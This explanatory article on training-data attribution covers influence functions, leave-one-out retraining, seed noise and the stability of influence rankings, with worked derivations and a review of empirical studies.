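# Training randomness, group effects and duplicates in training-data attribution

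## What does it mean to attribute a model's output to a training example?

Training-data attribution traces a model's behaviour back to the examples in its training data. The question is usually counterfactual. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) defines the task as estimating how a model's output would change if one removed a training example or gave it a different weight. In *dattri*, a software library for attribution, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) list uses such as finding wrong labels, selecting training data, and working out compensation for copyright holders.

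In an early success, *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) traced one of a classifier's errors to four training records. Koh and Liang started with the records of about 20,000 diabetic patients and deleted 20 of the 24 children under ten. None of those 20 had returned to hospital, whereas three of the remaining four had. They then trained a simple classifier to predict which patients would return, and it misjudged many children in the test set. When they scored every training record for its effect on one of those errors, the four children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next record. Reading the classifier's coefficients would not have revealed the problem, since 14 of its 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one marking a child.

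That classifier was a logistic regression, which has a single best setting of its parameters that training can reliably find. Much of the difficulty with attribution arises because neural networks have no such setting.

### Training runs and seeds

A model is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. A training run is one execution of the training procedure on a dataset, from initialisation to final model. The procedure uses a loss, a number that is large when the model does badly on an example. A language model's loss on a sentence is high when the model gave the sentence's actual words a low probability. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. At each step, the procedure averages the gradients of a small batch of examples and shifts the weights slightly in the opposite direction. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training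 Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, point out that in a model trained this way, an example can affect the result only through its gradients. Most of the attribution methods that need less computation rely on this.

The query is the test input or output for which one wants to attribute the model's behaviour. Calculating the attribution also requires a measured output, which is a single number computed from the model on that query, such as its loss on a test image or the probability it gives to a particular answer.

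A training run involves a good deal of chance. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, describe the sources. The initial weights are random, and the training procedure shuffles the data, often anew for each pass. It may also alter examples at random, for instance by flipping an image left to right (augmentation), and for some networks it switches off random parts of the network (dropout). Other kinds of model have additional sources of randomness. Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, studied image generators whose loss contains fresh random noise at every step.

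A computer produces these "random" numbers from a starting number, the seed, using a fixed formula, so the same seed gives the same choices. One run can have several seeds. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) uses separate seeds for initial weights, data order and augmentation, and varies one while holding the other two fixed. If only the data order varies, the network sees the same altered images in a different sequence. The language-model runs in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) have just two seeds, one for initial weights and one for data order.

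Repeating a training run with the same seed gives the same result only if the hardware is also made deterministic. Graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and rounding makes the totals differ slightly. Summers and Dinneen measured a difference of 0.003% in the output of one such operation. No seed controls this variation. The library they tested lets users turn it off, but doing so reduces speed by about 15%. Dufour and colleagues left it on and trained the same image generator 24 times with every seed fixed. The final weights typically still differed by 5 to 6% of their overall size, although the quality score of the generated images barely changed.

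Training noise is the variation in a model's output between training runs that use the same data but different random seeds. Its size relative to the effect of one example has to be measured.

### The effect of a removal

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, describe machine learning as three steps: choose the data, train on them, measure something about the result. In symbols, let D be a dataset of n examples and s the random choices of a run. Write A(D, s) for the weights that training produces and m for the measured output. The leave-one-out effect of an example z is the change in m when one removes z and retrains:

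Δ(z) = m(A(D − z, s′)) − m(A(D, s))

The group effect of a set of examples G has the same form, with the whole set removed together:

Δ(G) = m(A(D − G, s′)) − m(A(D, s))

If m is the loss on a test question, a positive Δ means the example helped, because the loss was higher without it. Some papers subtract in the opposite order, which flips the sign. The definitions don't specify whether s′, the random choices of the second run, should equal s.

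Measuring the leave-one-out effect of each of n training examples takes n + 1 training runs, even if training is deterministic. Measuring the effect of every group is infeasible, because n examples form 2ⁿ possible subsets. *Bergson* (2026), a guide to another attribution library, describes the usual approach, which is to approximate the effects of single examples and assume that a group's effect is roughly the sum of its members' effects.

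An influence score is the number an attribution method gives to a training example for a query. The attribution target is the exact counterfactual quantity the score should estimate. Most of the literature uses the leave-one-out effect as the target, sometimes implicitly.

### Deriving the influence function

The influence function is a formula from robust statistics that estimates, without retraining, the effect of removing a training example. It calculates how the model would change if the example's weight in the training loss were reduced slightly.

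Let L(z, θ) be the loss on example z when the model has weights θ, and let J(θ) be the average loss over all n training examples. Suppose that training finds the weights θ̂ that minimise J. Now subtract a small multiple ε of the loss on z, and let θ(ε) be the weights that minimise the new objective:

θ(ε) = the minimiser of J(θ) − ε L(z, θ)

At ε = 0 this is the original model. At ε = 1/n the example's contribution to the average has gone completely, which amounts to removing it. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for every ε

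∇J(θ(ε)) − ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiate this equation with respect to ε and then set ε = 0. The first term gives H θ′(0), where H is the Hessian of J, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves around θ̂. The second term gives −∇L(z, θ̂). Hence H θ′(0) = ∇L(z, θ̂), and if H has an inverse,

θ′(0) = H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

This is the speed and direction in which the best weights move as z loses weight. Going the full distance ε = 1/n in a straight line gives an estimate of the retrained weights, θ̂ + (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂). The chain rule then turns a change in weights into a change in the measured output, by an inner product with the gradient of m:

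Δ(z) ≈ (1/n) ∇m(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The gradient of L is large for examples that the model still gets wrong, so outliers have high influence scores. Koh and Liang interpret the inverse Hessian as the resistance of the rest of the data. This resistance is low, and z has more influence, when z pulls the weights in a direction that barely changes the loss on the other examples.

For example, suppose the model is a single number θ, the loss on a data point x is ½(θ − x)², and the data are 1, 2 and 6. Training sets θ to the mean, 3. The Hessian is 1 and the gradient of the loss on the point 6 is −3, so the formula predicts that removing that point changes θ by −3/3 = −1, to 2. Retraining without it gives 1.5, the mean of 1 and 2. The formula underestimates the change because it is accurate only when the removed point is a small fraction of the data, and here it is a third. With a thousand points,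 the estimated change would be off by 0.1%.

A large network's Hessian is too big to store, since even a million weights give it a trillion entries. Koh and Liang approximate the product H⁻¹∇m once for each query and then take its inner product with each training example's gradient.

Two other families of methods don't use the Hessian. Gradient-similarity methods, such as TracIn, score an example by how closely its gradient aligns with the query's, either at the end of training or at several points during it. Retraining-based methods train many models on different subsets of the data and compare the outputs of those trained with and without the example. According to *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023), accurate results require tens of thousands of training runs or more.

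### Where neural networks break the derivation

The derivation assumes that the loss has a unique minimum, that training has reached it, that the Hessian is invertible, and that the removal is small enough for a linear approximation to be accurate. Logistic regression with a standard penalty on large weights meets these conditions, and Koh and Liang found that predicted and actual changes matched closely in that setting.

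A neural network typically has more weights than training examples, so many settings of the weights fit the data equally well, and which one training reaches depends on where it starts. If the loss is flat in some direction, the Hessian H has no inverse, and if the loss curves downwards, the inverse has the wrong sign in that direction. The standard remedy is damping, which adds a small constant to the diagonal of H. Engineers also tend to stop training before it reaches any minimum.

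Deng and colleagues tested how well the scores from nine attribution methods, including influence functions and gradient similarity, correlated with the results of actual leave-one-out retraining. All nine beat chance on logistic regression, but none did on neural networks. Training noise can also weaken this correlation, so the result alone does not show that the methods' formulas are wrong.

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) removed single examples from the training data of various networks and split the difference between the influence estimate and the retrained model into five parts. Three parts accounted for most of the difference. First, influence functions describe a small move away from the trained weights, whereas retraining starts again from the initial ones. Second, damping keeps the weights near their trained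 values. Third, when the original training stopped early, some of the change from retraining is unrelated to the removed example. The errors from the linear approximation and from inexact matrix arithmetic were much smaller.

Bae and colleagues then defined a quantity that influence functions do estimate, the proximal Bregman response function. To compute it, one starts from the trained weights and raises the loss on z, with penalties for changing the model's predictions on the training data and for moving the weights far. For a small network trained on handwritten digits, influence scores had a correlation of 0.98 with this target but −0.55 with the results of retraining from scratch, even though the retrained networks started from the same initial weights as the original. They tested only 20 removals per network, so the individual figures are rough, but the scores matched the new target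 far better in all five networks. They conclude that the scores accurately estimate a different quantity from the one people had in mind. This defends the formula, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what retraining without the example would do.

Whether a favourable result counts as a success also depends on what the attribution is meant to estimate. Koh and Liang reported a correlation of 0.86 for a convolutional network that had not converged, but they had retrained it from its existing weights.

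Unrolled differentiation differentiates through the actual steps of a training run, so it doesn't need to assume that training reached a minimum. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) notes that it tends to work better than influence functions but needs more computing resources. The derivative is specific to that run's initial weights and batches.

### What "the effect of example z" leaves out

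In a hypothetical case, a language model assigns a probability of 0.80 to 1931 as the year a certain bridge opened. Its training data includes example z, a news item that gives that year. When an engineer deletes z and retrains with the same seed, the probability falls to 0.74. Retraining without z but with a different seed gives 0.85. So z appears to have either raised or lowered the probability, depending on which retrained model is compared with the original.

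Suppose the training data also contain an encyclopedia entry with the same date. If we permanently remove that entry, deleting z lowers the probability from 0.78 to 0.05. The news item becomes decisive even though its text is unchanged. If we keep the encyclopedia entry and measure the model's top answer instead of a probability, the answer is 1931 in every run, with or without z, so z has no effect.

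These numbers are all correct, but they measure different targets. A statement about the effect of z means little unless it specifies which runs to compare, which other examples stay in the data, and which output to measure.

When a model generates its own training data, measuring the effect of one example also requires choosing whether to hold the later data fixed. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) describes a learner that acts, receives a reward, updates itself and acts again. To find the effect of the first reward, one can either keep the second round as it happened or let the altered learner act again. Rege constructs a case in which the two answers have opposite signs, though they are the same when the dataset is fixed. Rege also observes that apparent disagreements in this area about the quality of estimates are often disagreements about which counterfactual is being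 studied.

For ordinary training on a fixed dataset, three difficulties remain. Retraining with another seed may change the output as much as removing the example does. The effects of removing examples one at a time may not add up to the effect of removing them together. And when several examples carry the same information, each can look irrelevant on its own, even though removing all of them would change the model's behavior.

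## Is the effect of removing one example larger than the effect of changing the random seed?

In most direct comparisons, changing the random seed altered a neural network more than removing one training example did, though there are exceptions, some of them large. An effect smaller than the variation between seeds can still be real. Averaging over enough training runs will reveal it, but this can take thousands of runs.

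### The study that posed the problem

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, treated the leave-one-out effect as a random variable because it depends on the seeds of the training runs with and without the example. They trained networks many times with and without each example, then checked whether the mean effect of removing it was large compared with the variation caused by the seeds.

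Retraining for every example takes a lot of computation, so the researchers used small image classifiers and little data. One dataset, MNIST3, had 150 training images and 900 test images of handwritten digits from three classes. The other had 500 training and 500 test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They measured the loss on every test image with and without each training image, for a total of 135,000 training-test pairs for MNIST3 and 250,000 for CIFAR-10. For each removal, they used ten seeds and kept the model from each of the last five epochs (passes through the data), which gave 50 models with the example and 50 without.

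The standard deviation of the effect was often larger than the mean absolute effect. Noise inflates that mean, because random differences don't cancel once their signs are dropped. If the noise is normally distributed, an example with no effect at all has a mean absolute effect of 0.8 standard deviations. Under the same assumption, the standard deviation is larger than the mean absolute effect whenever the true average effect is below about 0.73 standard deviations.

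Nguyen and colleagues also computed a p-value for each pair, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the example had no effect. Researchers usually treat an effect as detected when the p-value is below 0.05. These are the averages over all pairs for a network with two convolutional layers:

| Data | What varied between runs | Mean p-value |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST3 | Initial weights | 0.331 |
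| MNIST3 | Composition of batches | 0.025 |
| CIFAR-10 | Initial weights | 0.692 |
| CIFAR-10 | Composition of batches | 0.487 |

For the last setting, the paper gives 0.487 in one table and 0.623 in two others. With either value, most single-example effects on CIFAR-10 are too small to distinguish from noise. On MNIST3, most effects become detectable when all runs start from the same weights.

However, the test's p-values are too small, which makes effects look more certain than they are. The test subtracts the loss of every model trained with the example from the loss of every model trained without it, and treats the resulting 50² = 2,500 differences as independent measurements. These differences come from only 100 losses, and the five checkpoints of one run resemble each other. The test's formula would understate the standard error of the mean by a factor of 7 if the checkpoints were fully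 independent, and by a factor of 16 if those from the same run were identical.

Something else seems to raise the p-values. When no example has any effect, the p-values from a valid test average 0.5, and real effects lower that average, so means of 0.692 and higher are suspicious. One possible cause is that Nguyen and colleagues used the same starting weights with and without the example. The two sets of losses may then rise and fall together, which would make their difference less noisy than the formula assumes. The p-values are best used as a rough guide to which settings are noisier.

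Nguyen and colleagues conclude that larger models are noisier, but two problems with their comparison weaken the evidence. They report that on MNIST3 with varied batches, the mean p-value was 0.025 for a two-layer network, 0.370 for a three-layer network and 0.786 for a vision transformer. However, the paper's full list of experiments labels the three-layer runs as having varied initial weights, and in that setting the two-layer network's mean p-value was 0.331, almost the same as the three-layer network's. The transformer was also pretrained on other images, and they fine-tuned only a small set of added weights, so it differed from the other networks in more than size.

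The amount of data had no consistent effect either. With varied initial weights, the mean p-value on MNIST3 was 0.058 for 30 training images, 0.714 for 90 and 0.331 for 150. For the full MNIST dataset of 60,000 images, it was 0.761, based on a sample of 1,000 pairs. Single examples should matter little in a dataset that large, since the influence function predicts effects that shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training images.

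Every experiment with convolutional networks had some low-noise pairs, though usually a minority, and the transformer had practically none. Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attribution only for low-noise pairs, but these are hard to identify. Even if no example had any effect, a valid test with a cut-off of 0.05 would pass about 12,500 of the 250,000 CIFAR-10 pairs. Retraining with new seeds would show which of the selected pairs pass again.

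### Why changing the seed matters so much

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 while varying the initial weights, data order or augmentation alone, or all three together, with 4,000 runs for each arrangement. After one epoch, each source of randomness alone produced 25 to 40% less variance in test accuracy than all three together. After 64 epochs, however, varying only the initial weights produced almost as much variation as varying all three, with standard deviations of 0.158 and 0.160 percentage points respectively.

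Training amplifies tiny differences. Jordan multiplied a single initial weight by 1.001 and changed nothing else. After 128 epochs, the altered network and the original gave different predictions for 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks trained with entirely different seeds. Changing only the first batch of data had a similar effect.

Removing a training example is also a small change. It alters the first batch that would have contained the example, and from then on the runs with and without it can diverge almost as if they had different seeds. After long training, the difference between two runs with the same seed may be weak evidence of the example's effect, because some other trivial change might have moved the output just as far, in either direction.

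These differences largely disappear in a network's overall accuracy. Jordan estimated that after 64 epochs, accuracy on an unlimited supply of test images would vary between seeds by only 0.033 percentage points. Results on individual images vary much more. Of 60,000 networks that differed only in their seeds, 36.2% classified one test image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. Errors on different images are nearly independent, so they average out over a test set of 10,000. Attribution often concerns a single query, where this averaging can't happen.

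Hyland and Tople (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Intrinsic Privacy of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, measured how far the weights move when one training example is swapped for another and when the seed changes. They wanted to know whether the randomness of training could help hide whether a person's record was in the data. They trained logistic regressions and networks with one small hidden layer on four datasets, with roughly 10,000 to 26,000 runs for each combination of model and dataset. Changing the seed almost always moved the weights further than swapping an example.

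Their figures imply that a typical change of seed moved the weights of a logistic regression 15 to 57 times as far as the largest move they saw from a swap. For the small networks, it was three to five times as far. Logistic regression has a single best solution, but they stopped training early and never reduced the step size, so runs ended at different points around it.

Hyland and Tople argue that a new seed usually has the larger effect because it changes the contents of almost every batch, whereas a swap affects only the batches that include the swapped example. In a few cases, a swap moved a network's weights about as far as a new seed did. They suspect that in those cases the example came up near the start of training.

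These ratios may exaggerate the effect of seeds on a model's behaviour. Swapping two hidden units of a network, along with their connections, changes the weights but leaves every output the same.

### How many training runs does it take to measure one effect?

Suppose that removing an example shifts the average output by δ, and that the output has a standard deviation of σ across seeds. Train N networks with the example and N without it, all with independent seeds. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/N). To have an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the 5% significance level, δ must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the 80% chance). Solving for N gives

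N ≈ 2 × 7.84 × (σ/δ)²

Detecting an effect as large as σ takes about 16 runs with the example and 16 without. Detecting an effect one tenth as large takes about 1,570 of each. If the five checkpoints of a run count as one measurement, the ten seeds that Nguyen and colleagues used are enough to reliably detect only effects above about 1.25σ. Many of the effects they could not detect may therefore be real.

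Jordan's networks classified one test image correctly in 36.2% of runs. If the output is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, its standard deviation across seeds is 0.48. If removing a training example changes the chance of a correct answer by one percentage point, detecting that effect would take about 36,000 runs with the example and another 36,000 without it.

The effect of removing one example is harder to distinguish from seed noise in larger datasets. If the effect shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, while the noise stays the same, doubling the dataset quadruples the number of training runs needed to detect the effect.

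Pairing can lower the cost. For each seed, one trains a network with the example and another without it, keeping every other random choice the same, and then averages the differences. If the outputs of paired runs have a correlation of ρ, each difference has a variance of 2σ²(1 − ρ), so the required number of pairs is

N ≈ 2 × 7.84 × (1 − ρ) × (σ/δ)²

The table gives the number of runs needed with the example. The same number is needed without it.

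| Size of effect | Independent seeds | Paired, ρ = 0.9 | Paired, ρ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ/10 | 1,568 | 157 | 16 |
| σ/30 | 14,112 | 1,411 | 141 |
| σ/100 | 156,800 | 15,680 | 1,568 |

How much pairing saves depends on whether paired runs stay close. Jordan's results suggest that in long training they don't. Disagreement was 5.14% after a tiny change to a weight and 5.19% with new seeds, which implies a correlation of about 1 − 5.14/5.19, or 0.01. Pairing would then save only about 1% of the runs. In shorter training, the rates were 7.0 to 7.5% and about 8.5%, which implies a correlation of 0.12 to 0.18. Removing an example late in training might disturb the run less than changing a weight does.

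### "Not broken, just noisy"

Several studies have found that influence scores fail to predict the results of leave-one-out retraining in neural networks. Mlodozeniec and colleagues reply that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". Removing one example from a large dataset barely shifts the distribution of outputs, so a comparison between a few retrained models mostly measures the effect of changing the seed. A method could predict the average shift well and still show almost no correlation with the outcome of any single run.

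One experiment tested this with a small network of three hidden layers, trained on UCI Concrete, a dataset for predicting the strength of concrete from eight measurements. The experiment used unrolled differentiation to predict how removing a single example would affect one query. The correlation between these predictions and individual retrained models was close to zero. When both the predictions and the retrained outputs were averaged over hundreds of seeds, the correlation approached 0.9. The original and retrained models had independent seeds, so this result didn't rely on pairing them.

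The experiment shows that single examples can have consistent effects that a method can predict, even when those effects can't be seen in any single run. It used a small network and a compute-intensive method, so we can't infer from it how well methods that need less compute would work on a large network.

Li, Le and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on a language model in *LoRIF*, a paper on a version of the influence function that compresses stored gradients to save space. They trained GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) for three epochs on 1,024 Wikipedia passages. Before computing any scores, they picked 50 passages at random for removal. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each lacked one of these passages, for a total of 2,550 runs.

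To compare training with and without a passage, they removed it from its own batch, which shrank from eight passages to seven, and left the other batches as they were. If they had let every later passage move forward by one place, all the following batches would have changed. They also gave paired runs the same initial weights, turned dropout off and set the software to use deterministic calculations.

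For each of 487 queries, they ranked the 50 removals by measured effect on the loss, averaged over the seeds, and compared this with the ranking by average influence score. The mean rank correlation was 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGRA, an earlier method of the same kind. Both are clearly above zero, so the scores contain information about the effects of individual passages. The 95% interval for LoRIF, 0.385 to 0.408, reflects only the choice of queries. Different seeds or a different set of 50 passages could move the result further.

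A correlation of 0.4 leaves much of the variation unexplained. Some of it may be noise that remains after averaging over 50 seeds, and some may be error in the scores. Li and colleagues do not report how much the effects varied between seeds, a figure that would help to separate the two.

Nguyen and colleagues found some evidence that noise is only part of the problem. When they kept only the pairs whose true effects had p-values of 0.05 or less, the methods' average scores agreed better with retraining, but the correlation was still weak. If noise were the only cause, the correlation should have improved more. This evidence is limited because, with ten seeds, some of the selected pairs probably met the threshold by chance. They also trained their networks on very few images, and removing one of 150 images is a large change for a method that assumes small ones.

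### Examples that matter a great deal

Some single examples have effects far larger than the noise. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) searched for such examples in image datasets. They measured how much including a training image changes the probability, over training runs, that a network classifies a given image correctly.

The effect of removing one training image is most clearly larger than the effect of changing the seed when the query is that same image. Suppose a photograph of a cat is labeled "dog". Networks trained on it may predict "dog" nearly every time, while networks trained without it almost always predict "cat". Removing the photograph then lowers the probability of "dog" by close to 100 percentage points, and a handful of runs is enough to see this. The same can happen with unusual images that are correctly labeled.

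Finding large effects on other images is harder, because any training image might affect any test image. Feldman and Zhang trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data, so each image was left out of about 30% of the training sets. To estimate a training image's effect on a test image, they took the share of networks trained with it that classify the test image correctly and subtracted the same share for networks trained without it.

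This subsampling estimator is efficient because every network is used to estimate the effect of every training image. For CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images, the estimates came from 4,000 networks. For each image, about 2,800 networks were trained with it and 1,200 without it, so the standard error of an estimate is at most 1.7 percentage points. Training a separate set of 1,200 networks without each image would take 60 million runs.

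The dataset also has 10,000 test images, which makes 500 million training-test pairs. With so many pairs, chance alone could produce apparent effects of around ten percentage points. Feldman and Zhang listed only pairs with an estimated effect of at least 15 points. In many of the strongest pairs, the two images were nearly identical.

The estimator measures something slightly different from leave-one-out retraining, because each network also lacks a random 30% of the other images. Suppose that networks classify a query correctly if they were trained on at least one of two near-identical training images, and incorrectly otherwise. Removing one of these images from the full dataset would not affect whether networks classify the query correctly. In the subsampling experiment, however, about 30% of the networks that lack one image also lack the other and misclassify the query, so the estimated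 effect of each image is about 30 percentage points.

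## Do the same examples rank as most influential when the model is retrained?

Whether the same examples rank highest after retraining depends on the scoring method. In small image classifiers, scores based on gradient similarity rank training examples in much the same order when the random seed changes, while the rankings from influence functions and leave-one-out retraining are almost unrelated from one seed to the next. Some recent papers also report stable rankings, but not all of those results come from retraining the model.

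Three kinds of agreement are easy to confuse. A method is repeatable if it gives similar rankings for models trained with different seeds. Two methods agree if they rank the examples similarly for the same model. A method is accurate if its ranking matches the measured effects of removing examples. A method can be repeatable without being accurate. For example, ranking training documents by length would give the same result for every seed but would be useless for finding influential examples.

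### Comparing two rankings

The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation. If d is the difference between an example's two ranks and there are n examples without ties, then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The rank correlation is 1 when the two orders are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. It counts every example equally, including the many that have little influence, but most users only look at the top of the list. The Jaccard overlap of the top k compares only the top examples. It is the number of examples in both top-k lists divided by the number in at least one.

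Suppose there are 20 examples, and in the second run the top three swap places with the next three. Six examples move by three ranks each, so Σd² = 54 and Spearman's ρ = 1 − 324/7,980 = 0.96. Yet the two top-three lists share no examples, so their Jaccard overlap is 0.

*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports a milder case, for weights on 75 features rather than for training examples. With different samples of 2,000 evaluation prompts, the sets of weights had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The lists of the top five features had a Jaccard overlap of 0.25 to 0.67, so two lists shared two to four features.

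### Changing the seed, the data order or the batch size

Karthikeyan K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, trained small networks on 1,000 images to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and on about 800 to tell the letter A from B. They changed the initial weights, the data order or the batch size, one at a time, and each time ranked all the training images again by influence on each of 200 test images. The table gives the average rank correlation for the digits and, in brackets, the share of the top 10% that two rankings had in common. For two random rankings, that share would be 10%.

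| Method | New initial weights | New data order | New batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.04 (19%) | 0.05 (17%) | 0.12 (27%) |
| Influence function | 0.01 (26%) | 0.07 (33%) | 0.01 (30%) |
| TracIn | 0.83 (56%) | 0.95 (79%) | 0.94 (75%) |
| Representer points | 0.91 (62%) | 0.98 (84%) | 0.98 (80%) |
| Gradient dot product | 0.66 (59%) | 0.77 (82%) | 0.70 (76%) |
| Gradient cosine | 0.87 (55%) | 0.96 (71%) | 0.95 (72%) |

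The last four methods all rely on some kind of similarity. Three compare gradients, and TracIn does so at several checkpoints. The fourth, representer points, compares the outputs of the network's last hidden layer for the two images and weights the result by the training image's remaining error.

In Karthikeyan K and Søgaard's experiments, the similarity methods kept most of their order when the model was retrained, but often lost a large part of their top 10%. For the letters, gradient cosine had a rank correlation of 0.82 between networks with different initial weights, but only 35% of the top 10% stayed the same. These results are more mixed than the paper's description of every method as extremely sensitive.

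Leave-one-out retraining did badly even though each pair of runs, with and without the example, started from the same initial weights. The classifiers were 95 to 100% accurate, so removing one image probably had little real effect on most test images, and the rankings mainly reflected training noise.

Karthikeyan K and Søgaard inverted the exact Hessian and found that small changes in damping also changed the influence function's scores a lot. The inverse magnifies directions in which the loss is nearly flat, and these directions can differ between trained networks. The influence function's lists of top examples still overlapped across runs more than chance would predict. Perhaps the same images had large scores in every run, but their signs flipped.

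### Do the scores match the effects of removal?

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested the accuracy of influence scores rather than their repeatability. For a given test image, they removed each of the 40 highest-scoring training images in turn, continued training from the existing weights, and compared the scores with the changes in loss.

On MNIST, for the test image with the highest loss, the rank correlation was 0.87 for a network with 2,600 parameters and 0.22 for the much deeper ResNet-50. The correlation also varied with the test image, from 0.38 to 0.92 in a separate experiment with the small network. On Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, the correlation was 0.97 after training with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and 0.51 without it.

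These figures are imprecise. A correlation over 40 images has a standard error of around 0.16 when the true value is near zero, and each figure in the comparison of architectures comes from one test image. Weight decay also did not always raise the correlation, which for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 was 0.42 with weight decay and 0.69 without it.

The measured removal effects were also unreliable. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, the correlations for two test images were below 0.15. Basu and colleagues then trained the original network for two more epochs without removing anything. The loss fell by 0.68 on one test image and rose by 0.07 on the other. Such changes could easily hide the effect of removing a single training image.

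In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network. They found no significant effect of depth or width on the correlation, and attributed the earlier result to a lack of repetition. But on the larger image datasets, they found that accuracy fell sharply with size, and only a small network on MNIST had a significant correlation.

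Epifano and colleagues blame the way researchers check the scores. When they removed an example and resumed training on Iris, the test loss settled smoothly. On MNIST it jumped, which suggests the network had left the minimum the influence function describes. They also object to rank correlation, because two sets of results can both reach a correlation of 0.85 when only one gets the sizes of the effects right. That matters less to someone who only needs a ranking, so the first objection is more serious: the measured removal effects may themselves be unreliable.

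### What varied in the newer reports of stability?

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, looked for the training data behind induction heads in Pythia, a family of small open language models. Induction heads are parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns, so after "A B … A" they make B more likely. The paper reports that the top-ranked training samples were highly consistent across random seeds.

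Chen and colleagues describe what these seeds control only as "incidental randomness in the pipeline". The scoring method involves random choices, since it measures the head's behaviour on random sequences and estimates the Hessian from a subset of the training data. In their retraining experiments, they kept Pythia's original seeds and data order. The stable ranking therefore probably means that repeating the estimate on the same training run gives the same top samples. A usable method needs this stability, but it doesn't show whether a new training run would have the same top samples.

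Separate evidence suggests that the scores are accurate for large groups. When Chen and colleagues blocked gradients from the highest-scoring samples, up to 10% of the total, the heads formed later or more weakly. Blocking the same number of random samples had little effect. This supports the choice of the top tenth as a whole, but not the order within it.

In *From Behavior to Provenance*, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) tested both repeatability and accuracy on a small model that makes predictions from tables. They trained it on 5,000 synthetic tasks and scored each task for its effect on average performance across 22 real datasets. Across a mixture of seeds and checkpoints, the rank correlation was 0.85 for the influence function, 0.80 for TracIn, 0.78 for TRAK and 0.70 for a method based on similar internal representations. Summing scores by task type raised these correlations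 slightly.

Bouadi and colleagues then removed each method's top 500 tasks and retrained. Performance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, fell by 0.008 more than after random removals for the influence function, 0.002 more for TracIn and 0.001 more for TRAK. It fell by 0.005 less for representation similarity, so that method chose worse than chance even though it is fairly repeatable. Only the influence function's advantage over random removal is clearly larger than the noise, because random removals had a standard deviation of 0.004 in a similar test with 250 tasks. Bouadi and colleagues add that the influence function and TracIn can each be repeatable and still disagree about which tasks matter.

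The influence function's 0.85 is much higher than the 0.01 for handwritten digits. Averaging performance over 22 datasets removes much of the noise that affects a single query, and checkpoints from the same run share most of their history. The two studies also approximated or inverted the Hessian differently.

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) applies a harder test by comparing rankings from four different language models. The one- and seven-billion-parameter versions of OLMo2 shared 41.5% of their top examples and 49.5% of their bottom ones. For a third model, Gemma3-4B, between 12.5 and 15.2% of the bottom examples were at the top for the others, so an example can seem helpful for one model and harmful for another. *f-INE* (2025) is among the papers that vary the training seed instead. Its scores varied 64% less over three runs than those of an earlier method, LESS.

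### Why a stable score can be wrong

Suppose that removing an example raises the loss on a query by 0.05 in one training run and lowers it by 0.04 in another, and that the average over many runs is an increase of 0.005. A method that always predicts an increase of 0.005 is right about the average but wrong about both runs. One that always predicts 0.03 is wrong about the average too. Both methods give the same score for every seed, so comparing scores between seeds can't show which one is right about the average.

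Conversely, a method that correctly predicts an effect of 0.05 in the first run and −0.04 in the second looks unstable, because the effect itself differs between runs. Leave-one-out retraining has low repeatability for the same reason.

It is more informative to test a method on predictions whose cause is known. Karthikeyan K and Søgaard added a small mark to some training images and gave them the wrong label, so that the networks learned to give marked images that label. An accurate method should give these "poisoned" training images high scores when the test image is also marked. With scores averaged over 20 networks, every method passed on the digits. On the letters, representer points and the gradient dot product failed, although the scores from each had rank correlations of about 0.9 between networks with different initial weights.

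### Averaging scores over several models

Karthikeyan K and Søgaard recommend expected scores, meaning the average of an example's scores over many models trained with different seeds. A simple model of the noise predicts how much this helps. Suppose each score is the sum of a stable part, with variance V across examples, and independent noise from the training run, with variance W. Scores from two single runs then have a correlation of r = V/(V + W). Averaging over I models divides the noise variance by I, so the correlation between two such averages is

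r(I) = V/(V + W/I) = I r / (1 + (I − 1) r)

A correlation of 0.9 requires I = 9(1 − r)/r models, rounded up, where r is the correlation between single runs. That is three models if r is 0.8, 171 if r is 0.05, and 891 if r is 0.01.

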